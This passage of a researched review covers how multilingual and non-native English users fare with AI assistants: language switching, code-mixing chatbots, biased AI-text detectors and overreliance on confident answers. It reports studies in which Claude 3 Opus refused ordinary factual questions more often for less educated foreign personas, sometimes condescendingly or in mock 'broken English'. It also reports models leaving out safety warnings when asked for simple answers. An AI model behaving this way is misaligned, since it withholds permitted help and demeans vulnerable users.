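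Claude did not always favor the language of the earlier conversation. It replied in Arabic 81.3% of the time when the user switched from Spanish to Arabic, but in Spanish only 19.2% of the time when the user switched from Arabic to Spanish. Kim and colleagues suggest that training models to be consistent may lead them to stay in one language, but they did not test this explanation.

Telling the models to reply in the language of the latest message made almost no difference. With that instruction, Claude followed the switch to English 7.1% of the time. Bush and colleagues used a longer, more strongly worded version of this instruction, and their chatbots still sometimes replied in the wrong language.

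Newer models have replaced all five and may behave differently. Kim and colleagues also did not involve live users in writing the conversations, so the results do not show whether people would object to a reply in the earlier language. Some might want the conversation to stay in one language, for example if they had only pasted in an English sentence. On Curaçao and Aruba, students talking about food often switched between English and Papiamentu/o, and a chatbot that settled on one language would have made this harder.

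### Avoiding a language in case it fails

People also choose a language according to what they expect a tool to understand. In *Toward a Multilingual Conversational Agent*, Choi, Lee and Lee (2023) studied people who mix languages. According to Bush and colleagues, the participants thought of chatbots and voice assistants as speaking a single language and avoided languages they did not expect the tool to handle. After a failed exchange, they changed how they spoke.

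Two exchanges in the Caribbean study show how such an expectation could form. One student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries. The chatbot replied in Spanish, which shares many words with Papiamentu, and the student responded in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" Another student answered in Dutch, received a reply that jumbled Dutch and Papiamentu, and wrote in English that they had not understood the question.

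People can also expect a chatbot to fail in their language without having tried it. Ivanova, Fedorova and colleagues (2025), in *Surveying Professional Writers on AI*, questioned 301 writers who worked through Toloka, a platform for producing AI training data. Some speakers of Swahili, Urdu, Turkish, Tagalog and other languages were sure that chatbots could not speak their language, although ChatGPT supported it. Of these speakers, 60% had never tried using AI in a language other than English. Such a mistaken belief can last indefinitely if people don't test it.

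Other writers had good reasons to prefer English. On a scale where English counted as 10, they rated chatbots an average of 8.5 in French, 7.25 in Swahili and 4.0 in Yoruba, though some of these averages probably come from only one or two people. Even writers who were generally satisfied with chatbots in another language used English by default. Toloka's writers are also unusual because most of them work mainly in English.

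Experience with AI may also teach people to stay in English. Among 35 of the students on Curaçao and Aruba, students switched languages an average of 1.26 fewer times over the two chats for each point higher they rated their familiarity with AI on a five-point scale. The number of languages they spoke well made no measurable difference. Bush and colleagues suggest that frequent users have learned that English gets better answers. However, they did not plan this analysis in advance, and frequent users may just be in the habit of writing to AI in English.

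Bush and colleagues had also predicted that students would feel less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person. They asked students how much they agreed that switching was more comfortable with a chatbot, and how much they agreed that it was more comfortable with a person. Students who agreed with one statement should have disagreed with the other, but their two answers were almost unrelated. The survey did not find that students were less comfortable switching with chatbots, but a measure this unreliable could easily have missed a real difference.

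### Speaking to a voice assistant

Switching languages is usually harder with a spoken assistant than in a typed chat. Suppose a woman on Curaçao sets her smart speaker to English and asks it to add *bonchi* to her shopping list. Software that recognizes only English will match the word to the closest-sounding English one and may write down "bunchy". If she typed the Papiamentu word, it would at least reach the model intact.

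The problem was well known before assistants ran on large language models. When *A Survey of Code-switching* first appeared in 2021, no widely used spoken system could both understand and produce speech that mixes languages, although some could do so in limited situations.

Cihan, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Bilingual by default* that Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant did not support every language, and some functions worked only in certain languages, so many people had to speak a second language to use them. Bilingual people may know a word in that language but need a moment to recall it, especially when tired or distracted. Cihan and colleagues cite research in which speaking to an assistant in a second language took more mental effort than in a first language, and argue that this may lead some people to give up.

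Their remedy is to let people say each part of a command in whichever language comes to mind first. They also want users to be able to choose whether the assistant mixes languages in its replies, since some people may find mixed speech easier to follow and others may dislike it. Their argument is short, and they ran no experiment of their own. They explain why a single-language assistant might be tiring, but they do not measure how many people would use a mixed one.

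### Chatbots that mix languages themselves

In the best-known experiment on this question, conducted at Microsoft Research, users rated chatbots that mixed languages as more natural (Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues, *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?*, 2020). The 91 participants were people in India who were proficient in English and knew varying amounts of Hindi. Software could not yet mix languages well, so trained linguists secretly translated between each participant and an English chatbot, adding Hindi to its replies where the experiment required it.

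Everyone first talked to a version of the chatbot that used only English. About half then talked to a version that used some Hindi in every reply. The rest talked to a "nudging" version that started in English, added a little Hindi and monitored how the person responded.

The nudging version scored each message from 0 (all English) to 7 (all Hindi). It usually set the level of its next reply by averaging the last three messages, rounding down and adding a random number from 0 to 3:

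next level = average of last three messages, rounded down + random number from 0 to 3

The result could not go above 7. If the chatbot's last message was at level 3 and the person's last two were at levels 1 and 3, the average was 2.33, so the next reply would be between 2 and 5. If the person kept to English, the chatbot went back to English.

Participants rated the chatbot versions that mixed languages 5.28 out of 7 for conversational ability, compared with 4.46 for the English version. They also rated the mixed-language versions as seeming more human, at 5.24 compared with 4.39. When asked what had affected their ratings, 53% said the mixing had made their ratings more favourable and 13% said it had made them less favourable.

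The English version always came first, so part of the difference could be due to practice or to the novelty of a chatbot that suddenly used Hindi. Bawa and colleagues sensibly chose this order because people who had already used a mixing chatbot would judge an English one differently, but it makes the preference less certain than the ratings suggest. The results also give little reason to choose one mixing version over the other. Among people who mixed languages themselves, constant mixing scored 5.5 for seeming human and nudging scored 5.38.

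The experiment is better evidence that a chatbot's own language affects what people write. One participant began in English, noticed Hindi in the replies and wrote "Oh you speak Hindi? Sahi hai!", meaning roughly "Great!". Of the 91 participants, 64 mixed languages at some point. On Curaçao and Aruba, where the chatbot had instructions to use one language per reply, students wrote only 13 mixed messages. The people and languages were different, but the students might well have mixed more if the chatbot had done so first.

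A chatbot that mixes languages has to follow the patterns that bilingual people use. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people did a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed it when the mixing was predictable, but they enjoyed the task less and did worse at it when the mixing was random or ungrammatical. One example was "la fork", which puts a feminine Spanish article before a word whose Spanish equivalent, *tenedor*, is masculine.

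A person's first language may matter too. *Can code-switching improve the user experience with a dialogue system app* (2026) tested a spoken system for recording Choctaw, an Indigenous language of the United States. People whose first language was Choctaw were more receptive to a version that switched between Choctaw and English than to an English-only one.

A chatbot can be useful to people who mix languages without mixing them itself. Participants in the study by Choi, Lee and Lee cared more about whether a tool understood messages in mixed languages than about whether it replied the same way. They also wanted to know which languages it could handle. If a chatbot's greeting listed those languages, each in its own spelling, a student on Curaçao would know that Papiamentu was worth trying.

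## Answers given to people with limited English

Two-thirds of the students on Curaçao and Aruba mainly used English with AI, though probably few of them spoke it at home. AI models handle English best, but people who write it as a second language may still get worse answers than native speakers.

The best-known test of this is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to three models of that year: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B. A thousand of the questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The researchers presented the work at AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026.

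The researchers placed a short invented biography before each question. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, fixes old cars and "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei also fixes old cars but comes from a Russian village and writes, "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" Dr. Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai, describes her English as "not so perfect". As a baseline, the models also answered every question with no biography. The questions themselves were always in standard English, so the study tests how a description of the user affects the models' answers, not how well the models handle badly worded questions.

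### Accuracy with each biography

On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate when the user's biography described a non-native English speaker than when no biography was given. On SciQ, Claude and Llama 3 were also less accurate for non-native speakers, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Accuracy dropped most for the person with both limited English and little schooling.

These biographies differed in several ways, so the researchers also wrote pairs that differed only in education, one pair American and one Iranian. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

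| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
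| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Only Claude shows the pattern in the study's title. Its SciQ score fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, but by 4 for the less educated American and 1 for the more educated Iranian. GPT-4's scores barely changed. Llama 3's SciQ score fell by 21 points for the more educated American, but its TruthfulQA score was higher with every biography than without one. Llama 3's results look more like an effect of irrelevant text than bias against a group.

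Scores also depended a good deal on the exact wording of the biographies. With a different set, Claude scored about 80% on SciQ for less educated Iranians instead of 69%, and GPT-4 lost two or three points for less educated people from every country tested, including the United States. Foreign biographies did not always lower scores. With biographies of highly educated people from China, which the researchers adapted from those of real PhD students, Claude scored 81% to 82% on TruthfulQA, above its baseline of 78%.

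Education may therefore matter more than skill in English. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which tested models on prompts in the writing styles of invented people, also suggests this. Nine of the 14 personas with the worst results were "less than high school-educated".

### Refusals and broken English

Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no user biography was included. The rate was 3.8% for more educated foreigners and 3.0% for less educated Americans, so neither trait made much difference alone. Only Claude refused less educated foreign users more often, although MIT News (2026), in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, reports this of "the models". GPT-4 almost never refused anyone, and Llama 3 refused slightly less often with a biography than without.

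Some of the questions Claude refused to answer were about ordinary facts. When a user asked on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that this was unrelated to the user's interests, such as fishing and folk music. It answered the same question correctly for other users.

The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.7% of those given to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% of those given to highly educated users. If the 43.7% also holds for less educated foreigners alone, they got a condescending or mocking refusal to about 5 questions in 100.

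In some of these replies, Claude seems to have judged what the user could understand, as when it called a question too technical for someone from a small village. In others, it seems to have played the person in the biography. One reply began with the stage direction "\*speaks in simple, broken English\*" and went on to describe life "in my village". The prompt did not label the biography as a description of the user, so Claude may have taken it as a character to imitate. A real user could find either kind of reply insulting, but a clearer prompt might prevent the second kind.

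### When the user gives no biography

People seldom introduce themselves before asking a question, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) instead collected 12,519 prompts written by 124 native and non-native speakers of English. Each participant received a task and its intended answer, and wrote the prompt a model would need to reach that answer.

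On tasks with one correct answer, GPT-4o scored 94% with prompts from native speakers and 93% with prompts from non-native speakers. The gap was no more than about a point for any of the other four models. When the models inferred the rating a reviewer had given a food product, they did better with non-native writers (84% against 77% for GPT-4o), partly because they often interpreted native speakers' reviews as more positive than the writers intended.

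Telling a model that the user was a non-native speaker could affect its answers much more than the user's English did. When the researchers instructed Claude 3 Sonnet to respond as if to a non-native speaker, its score on non-native speakers' prompts fell from 87% to 63%. Its score on native speakers' prompts also fell to 63% with the same instruction. The scores fell partly because Claude answered several of the English prompts in Spanish, French or Indonesian. GPT-4o's score did not change.

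This suggests that much of the effect in the MIT study came from stating the user's background. But most of the non-native participants were advanced speakers, so the small gap is weak evidence about people who struggle to write a sentence in English.

### Imitations of weaker English

Studies of less fluent English mostly use software to imitate it. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software to rewrite English test questions with errors meant to resemble those of learners from eight first-language backgrounds. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 96.8% of the original school mathematics questions, 87.4% of the versions imitating French speakers and 71.7% of those imitating Arabic speakers.

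Much of this drop probably came from damage to the questions. When people checked a sample from all the tests, only 60% to 73% of the rewritten prompts, depending on the style, kept both their meaning and the information needed to answer. The four models also lost similar amounts despite very different abilities, as one would expect if many questions had become impossible to answer. In the Arabic style, for example, GPT-5.2 lost 25 points and Llama 3 8B lost 22. GPT-5.2 lost just over a point with typing errors at the lowest rate tested, which damaged fewer prompts.

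For *Lost in Translation: Measuring the Effect of Non-Native English*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests that Chinese speakers had made to chatbots, such as summarising or editing a text. A model translated each request into English several times, each time at set skill levels from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). Then 34 open models responded to 5,000 of the resulting prompts.

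The replies rarely repeated the prompts' spelling or grammar mistakes, but poorly organised prompts with a limited vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses. This is a problem for people who want help with an important letter because they cannot write it well themselves.

Each extra point of skill in one area raised reply quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so going from the lowest skill level to the highest would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. Using a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

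Content and mechanics affected answer quality the most, while grammar mattered less. At the lowest content level, the translating model had instructions to make ideas vague or omit necessary information, which would also weaken a native speaker's request. For second-language writers, including all the relevant details is probably more useful than correcting every verb.

### What an assistant remembers about a user

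Many assistants save notes from earlier conversations, so they can learn about a user without being given a biography in every prompt. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five recent, inexpensive models on everyday questions that a good answer had to address with certain facts. For example, if someone with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, the answer should warn them about carbon monoxide.

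Someone with limited English may ask for short, simple answers, and an assistant may save this as a lasting preference. When the saved notes included "Prefers short, simple answers", all five models tested left out essential facts more often. The share of answers with an omission rose from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5, from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna and from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Because the note contained no information about the user's English, the results do not show whether newer models still treat non-native speakers differently.

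Adding a request for simplicity to the question also increased omissions in all five models. With "Please keep it simple" in the question and no saved preference, the share of answers with omissions was 13% for Haiku, 26% for Luna and 51% for Gemini. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

Simple language does not require leaving out a warning. Cahyono had the models first list the essential points without seeing the notes about the user, then write a simple answer that included those points. In a test that combined a request for simplicity with notes about an anxious user who liked short answers, this method cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's omissions from 47% to 19%. The exact rates are uncertain because Cahyono used two models to judge what was missing, and no doctors or other experts checked the list of essential facts.

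### Help with writing in English

People also use AI to write English that someone else will read. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote short English texts about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, as well as a request to their boss for leave. Some, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept each with a single key.

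The suggestions cut the average time per text from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians (35%) and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans (30%). The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because their writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted was higher. But that speed includes what a person would have managed without help, and the Americans were already faster. The measure also falls automatically when someone accepts more suggestions, as the Indians did. Indians changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans, which is better evidence that the suggestions suited Indians less well, though the gap is small.

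The evidence is stronger that the suggestions made Indian writing more American. A simple program correctly identified whether the writer was Indian or American for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the requests for leave, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Other comparisons showed that Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' usual style more than Americans' writing moved towards the Indians'.

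AI suggestions could also change what people wrote about. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. One participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with their family. Another, writing with AI, described lights, sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", which would fit many festivals. Most people still wrote about what they liked. Among Indian participants, 13.9% chose Christmas with suggestions and 12.5% without.

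Someone applying for a job in Chicago may want a more American style, but someone describing their own festival probably doesn't. The suggestions did not significantly reduce grammar errors in the Indian participants' texts, so they gained more in speed than in correctness. Nearly all of them already spoke English, and most had degrees. People with limited English might gain more from the help, but they might also find it harder to notice when a suggestion changes their meaning.

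Researchers have an especially strong reason to want help with English, because many must publish in it whatever their first language. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study which, according to its title, found that AI-assisted writing is growing fastest among scientists who are less established or do not speak English. This shows demand for the help, but faster adoption does not by itself prove that these scientists publish more or better papers, since they may use the time saved to finish the same papers sooner.

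### Honest writers accused of using AI

Second-language writers can also face accusations of using AI when they have not. Schools and publishers use *AI-text detectors*, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Some rely on *perplexity*, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict. If a text has N tokens and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

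For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, but so does English with a small vocabulary and familiar phrases.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of these essays as AI-written, compared with 5.1% of essays by American eighth-graders. The two groups differed in age and task as well as first language, but a further test suggests that vocabulary played a part. When ChatGPT made the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a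 native speaker's, the detectors flagged fewer of them (*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025).

According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells detection software, responded that in its own findings a significant gap between native and non-native writers existed only in texts under 300 words, the company's recommended minimum.

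In the newest test on the same essays, Al Ali and colleagues found that Plagramme, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. This is better than earlier results, but the essays had been public for years, so developers could have used them to improve their detectors, and results on new essays might be worse. Perplexity did not explain Plagramme's errors, so the cause of the remaining gap is unknown.

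The same researchers found no consistent bias against non-native writers of Czech. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native speakers, a difference that could be due to chance. A small vocabulary makes text easier to predict, but mistakes make it harder. Czech has many word endings that learners can get wrong, and their essays were less predictable overall than those of native speakers.

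Whether a text is flagged as AI-written can depend more on the detector than on the writer. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. One detector flagged none of the manuscripts and another flagged all of them. Flagging none does not show that a detector is accurate, because a detector that never flags anything would get the same result. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot show whether the detectors were biased against non-native speakers.

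Professional editing by humans also changed how often detectors wrongly labeled manuscripts as AI-written. The rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% for one detector and rose from 19.9% to 27.3% for another. One of the researchers works for the editing company, whose rules allowed AI only for checking grammar.

Even Plagramme's lower error rate would be too high for a flag to count as proof that a student used AI. Suppose 10 of 100 second-language students used AI to write an essay and a detector flags all 10. If it also flags 23.1% of the other 90, or about 21 students, roughly two-thirds of the flagged students are innocent.

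## How far bilingual people rely on confident answers in each language

An assistant can answer the same question with "It's definitely Lilongwe" or "It could be Lilongwe". Linguists call phrases that show how sure a speaker is *epistemic markers*. They help users only if the assistant is right more often when it sounds sure and users take the markers into account, and both conditions can vary with the language.

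In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) first counted how often models gave wrong answers with certainty in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They then showed bilingual people only the opening words of an answer and asked whether they would accept the answer or look it up themselves.

### Confident and wrong in five languages

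GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024, each answered the same 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions three times in every language. Examples in the prompt showed the models how to add a comment such as "I have no doubt that it is C" or "I think it might be A". Three fluent speakers of each language sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong, and software trained on their choices sorted Llama's.

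GPT-4o's phrasing broadly matched how people speak each language. It used a weak phrase in 59% of its Japanese comments. Its comments were strong 80% of the time in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English.

When GPT-4o sounded certain, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% to 18% of the time in the other four languages. The rate was higher in those languages mainly because the model made more mistakes in them overall. In Japanese, for example, its error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher than in English across all answers and 3.6 points higher when it sounded certain, so its certainty was about as informative in both languages.

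The comparison is weakened because GPT-4o often did not follow the instruction to comment. It added a usable phrase to 89% of its French answers but only 29% of its English ones and 23% of its Mandarin ones. Rathi and colleagues excluded the other answers. If GPT-4o tended to comment in English on questions it could easily answer, its confident English answers would look more reliable than they were.

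The results for the smaller Llama model are harder to interpret. It answered only 23% of the German questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It did better in Japanese than in German, even though its developer officially supports German and not Japanese. A fault in the German prompts may explain these results better than poor German ability.

### Use the answer or look it up

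For the second half of the study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weak phrases in it.

Each person saw 30 geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. One question asked for the capital of Malawi and was followed by the start of a reply, "It is most likely", without the answer. People could choose "Use the AI's response" or "I'll look it up myself later". Because the answer was missing, they had to judge the reply by its wording and could not use what they already knew to check it.

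The study combines the two halves into an *overreliance risk*, the chance that a confident answer is wrong and a person accepts it anyway:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers people accept × share of confident answers that are wrong

Of 100 confident answers from GPT-4o in English, about 11 would be wrong, and people would accept seven or eight of those (66.34% × 11.26% = 7.47%). In Japanese, about 15 would be wrong, and people would accept about 12 of them (78.91% × 14.85% = 11.72%).

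| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers people accepted | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Overreliance risk with GPT-4o | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 11.7 |
| Overreliance risk with Llama 3.1 70B | 23.6 | 23.4 | 41.1 | 41.9 |

The risk with GPT-4o was 1.57 times as high in Japanese as in English. Its confident answers were wrong 1.32 times as often, and people accepted such answers 1.19 times as often, so the model's mistakes contributed more to the increase than people's trust did. Llama's confident answers were wrong more often in French than in English (43% against 36%), but people accepted fewer of them in French, so the risk was almost the same in both languages.

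### Why hedging in Japanese gave little protection

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but this may not protect Japanese speakers best from its mistakes. Bilingual people who took a hedge as a reason for caution in English were more willing to accept a hedged answer in Japanese.

This is probably because hedges are routine in Japanese. When people add "I think" to most statements out of politeness, listeners can't infer much about real doubt from the phrase, so they learn to disregard it. The same words stand out more in English, where people hedge less.

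If people rely more on answers in Japanese, this can cancel the benefit of more frequent hedging, as an example with partly invented numbers shows. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in each language and hedges 10 of them in English and 60 in Japanese. People accept 66% of the unhedged answers in English and 79% in Japanese, the same rates as for confident answers in the experiment. Suppose they also accept 30% of the hedged answers in English and 55% in Japanese. They would then accept 62 wrong answers in English and 65 in Japanese. If they accepted Japanese answers at the English rates, they would accept only 44 wrong answers in Japanese.

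The published overreliance risk counts only confident answers, so it excludes this effect. It also does not account for how often a model sounds confident. At most 41% of GPT-4o's Japanese comments were strong, so confident mistakes that people accept would make up at most 4.8% of all its commented answers in Japanese. The same calculation gives 3.1% in English and 5.1% in German. By this measure, German speakers may be at greater risk than Japanese speakers, but a full comparison would also have to include hedged mistakes that people accept.

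The categories also contain different phrases in different languages. The raters labelled "I think it is X" weak in Japanese but moderate in French and German. This could explain part of the apparent tendency to ignore weak Japanese phrases, because some of them are milder than the weak phrases in the other languages.

### What the trivia task leaves out

The calculation combines error rates from exam questions in dozens of subjects with acceptance rates from geography trivia. The researchers chose trivia that most people would find hard, so that they could not rely on their own knowledge. But a language model can easily name the capital of Malawi, for example, so accepting its answer was probably sensible in many cases. The same people might be more careful with medical questions, where a mistake matters more.

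The confident style was also artificial, because models' answers rarely include a statement of certainty unless someone asks for one. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied even more on plain answers, such as "The answer is Lilongwe", than on emphatic ones. In ordinary use, wrong answers stated plainly are therefore probably a bigger problem than wrong answers that begin "I'm certain".

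The error rates are out of date as well. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 6% of exam questions wrong on average across 42 languages. If its confident answers were wrong as often as its other answers and people accepted them at the rates in the experiment, the risk would be about 4% in English and 5% in Japanese. People may also have become more willing to accept answers since 2024, as assistants have improved.

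Newer models can still misjudge their own abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models remained overconfident about whether they would succeed at tasks, even after repeated failures, though some Claude models became much less overconfident. The study did not compare languages.

### How native speakers read the same phrases

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) asked people how certain they thought an AI was, rather than whether they would accept its answer. GPT-5 mini wrote answers with varying certainty in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to each answer. For example, someone might read "I am quite sure the answer is A" as anything from 60% to 90%.

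Japanese speakers gave confident phrases lower probabilities than speakers of the other languages did, yet in the Stanford study people accepted confident answers most often in Japanese. These results need not conflict, because the studies measured different things. A person may think that an AI sounds only 75% sure and still decide that this is good enough for a trivia question.

Rathi and colleagues compared the same bilingual people in two languages, whereas Terranova and colleagues compared separate groups of seven to ten people. With groups that small, a few unusually cautious raters could have lowered the Japanese average. Testing the same people in both languages isolates the effect of language better, though only among people fluent in both.

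Japanese hedges were also more ambiguous. For 25% of the Japanese phrases, the raters split into groups whose ranges did not overlap, compared with 14% of the English phrases. One such Japanese phrase meant "I can't assert it, but it may be A". Some raters seem to have read this double hedge as almost no confidence and others as moderate doubt, so the phrase would give at least one group the wrong impression.

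Terranova and colleagues also tested how well the confidence of 23 small and medium-sized open models matched their accuracy. English had the lowest calibration error, the measure described earlier for exam questions, and the difference was statistically significant for every language except French. Differences between languages remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, so fewer mistakes in English don't fully explain the better match.

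On multiple-choice questions, the probability that the model assigned internally to each option, which users never see, was the best guide to whether an answer was correct. Words such as "probably" were less reliable, and stated percentages were the least reliable. The models tended to give round figures such as 25%, 50% and 75%, and sometimes gave a confidence below 25% for an answer chosen from four options, which is lower than the chance of guessing correctly. Asking a small model for a percentage may therefore produce a more precise statement of confidence that is no more informative.

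### Confidence in languages with less text

*Instruction tuning*, the training on sample requests and replies that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can make a model's confidence less reliable in languages with less digital text. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on such samples, mostly in languages with plenty of digital text, and tested them in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was not in the samples, the models became more confident but no more accurate.

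The size of the effect depended on the model. With one set of samples, calibration error averaged over 42 languages rose from 5 to 32 points for Gemma 2 2B, but only from 4 to 5 points for Mistral 7B.

Huang and colleagues reduced the problem with *label smoothing*. In ordinary training, the model learns to give the next token in the sample a probability of 100%. With 10% smoothing, the target is slightly over 90%, and the rest is spread evenly over the other tokens, so training no longer rewards complete certainty. Gemma's calibration error fell from 32 to 4 points, and its accuracy hardly changed. The method is cheap for developers because it requires no extra text in Yoruba.

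*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) also found larger calibration errors in low-resource languages, averaging 27 points in one set of results, compared with 17 in high-resource languages. The model's confidence was also a weaker guide to which answers were right. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the model was more confident in the right one 78% of the time in high-resource languages but only 60% in low-resource ones. Chance would give 50%.

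Models may still contain useful signs that an answer is unreliable, even when the answer expresses no doubt. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested software meant to detect when a model has made something up. The models were much less accurate in languages such as Bengali, but the detectors remained reliable there if they had been trained on examples in the same language, and less so if they had been trained only on other languages. A company that wants to warn Bengali users about doubtful answers would therefore need labelled examples in Bengali.

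These three studies measured models, not people, so they cannot show whether Yoruba speakers accept confident answers more readily than English speakers do. If Yoruba speakers use hedges differently, results from Japanese or French may be a poor guide to Yoruba.

### Starting in Spanish or starting in English

A bilingual person's trust in an AI assistant may also depend on their experience with it in their other language. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with 32 people in writing-related jobs who knew English and Spanish. Each person used Llama 3.1 8B to help write two advertisements for the conservation charity World Wildlife Fund, one in each language. Half started in English and half in Spanish, with eight native speakers of each language in each group. The writers of the most persuasive advertisements earned bonuses of up to £10.

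The writers could ask the assistant to draft text, continue a sentence or rewrite a passage. Biswas and colleagues focused on drafting, the most popular feature. The assistant used the same model throughout. In separate tests, that model followed instructions and wrote persuasive text better in English than in Spanish.

The 16 people who started in English asked the assistant for 28 English drafts. The 16 who had already used it in Spanish asked for 10, which is 64% fewer. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The Spanish-first group's English advertisements also resembled the AI's text less closely.

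The pattern was the opposite in Spanish, where people asked for more drafts if they had used the assistant in English first. Fatigue with the tool is therefore a less likely explanation, because it should have reduced use in the second task whichever language came first.

But the English-first group used the drafting feature more than the Spanish-first group in both languages, so the two results are not independent evidence. Poor Spanish drafts could have discouraged the Spanish-first group, but people who began by writing alone may also have continued out of habit. With 16 people in each group, a few frequent users in one group could also produce much of the difference. The researchers did not show that the writers who got worse Spanish drafts were the ones who stopped asking for English drafts.

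The change in use had no measurable effect on how persuasive the advertisements were. In a second experiment, 720 people each read one text and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Donations were about the same whichever language the writer had started in. This was a weak test of quality, though, because donations barely varied between texts of any kind.

### When one task should not affect another

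Biswas and colleagues describe their result as a violation of *choice independence*. Here, choice independence means that how well an AI does one task should not affect someone's decision to use it for another, as long as its performance on the first reveals nothing about the second.

An earlier experiment supported the idea more clearly. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people predict how much water two fictional crops needed. The predictions were easy for one crop, because participants got a hint about which measurements mattered, and hard for the other. For each prediction, participants could use their own figure or delegate to an AI, whose record on each crop they had seen separately.

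People delegated the easy crop to the AI 46% of the time when it made the best possible predictions for both crops, but only 35% of the time when it was just as good on the easy crop and bad on the hard one. Delegation fell by a similar amount, from 52% to 41%, in a version with a different pattern of errors. People were giving up accurate predictions because the AI made mistakes on another task.

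The influence could also increase trust. When the AI was bad at the easy crop but good at the hard one, people sometimes delegated the hard crop to it more than to an AI that was good at both, perhaps because its strength stood out by contrast. A failure in one language might therefore make some people more willing to use an assistant in another, though the writing experiment did not find this.

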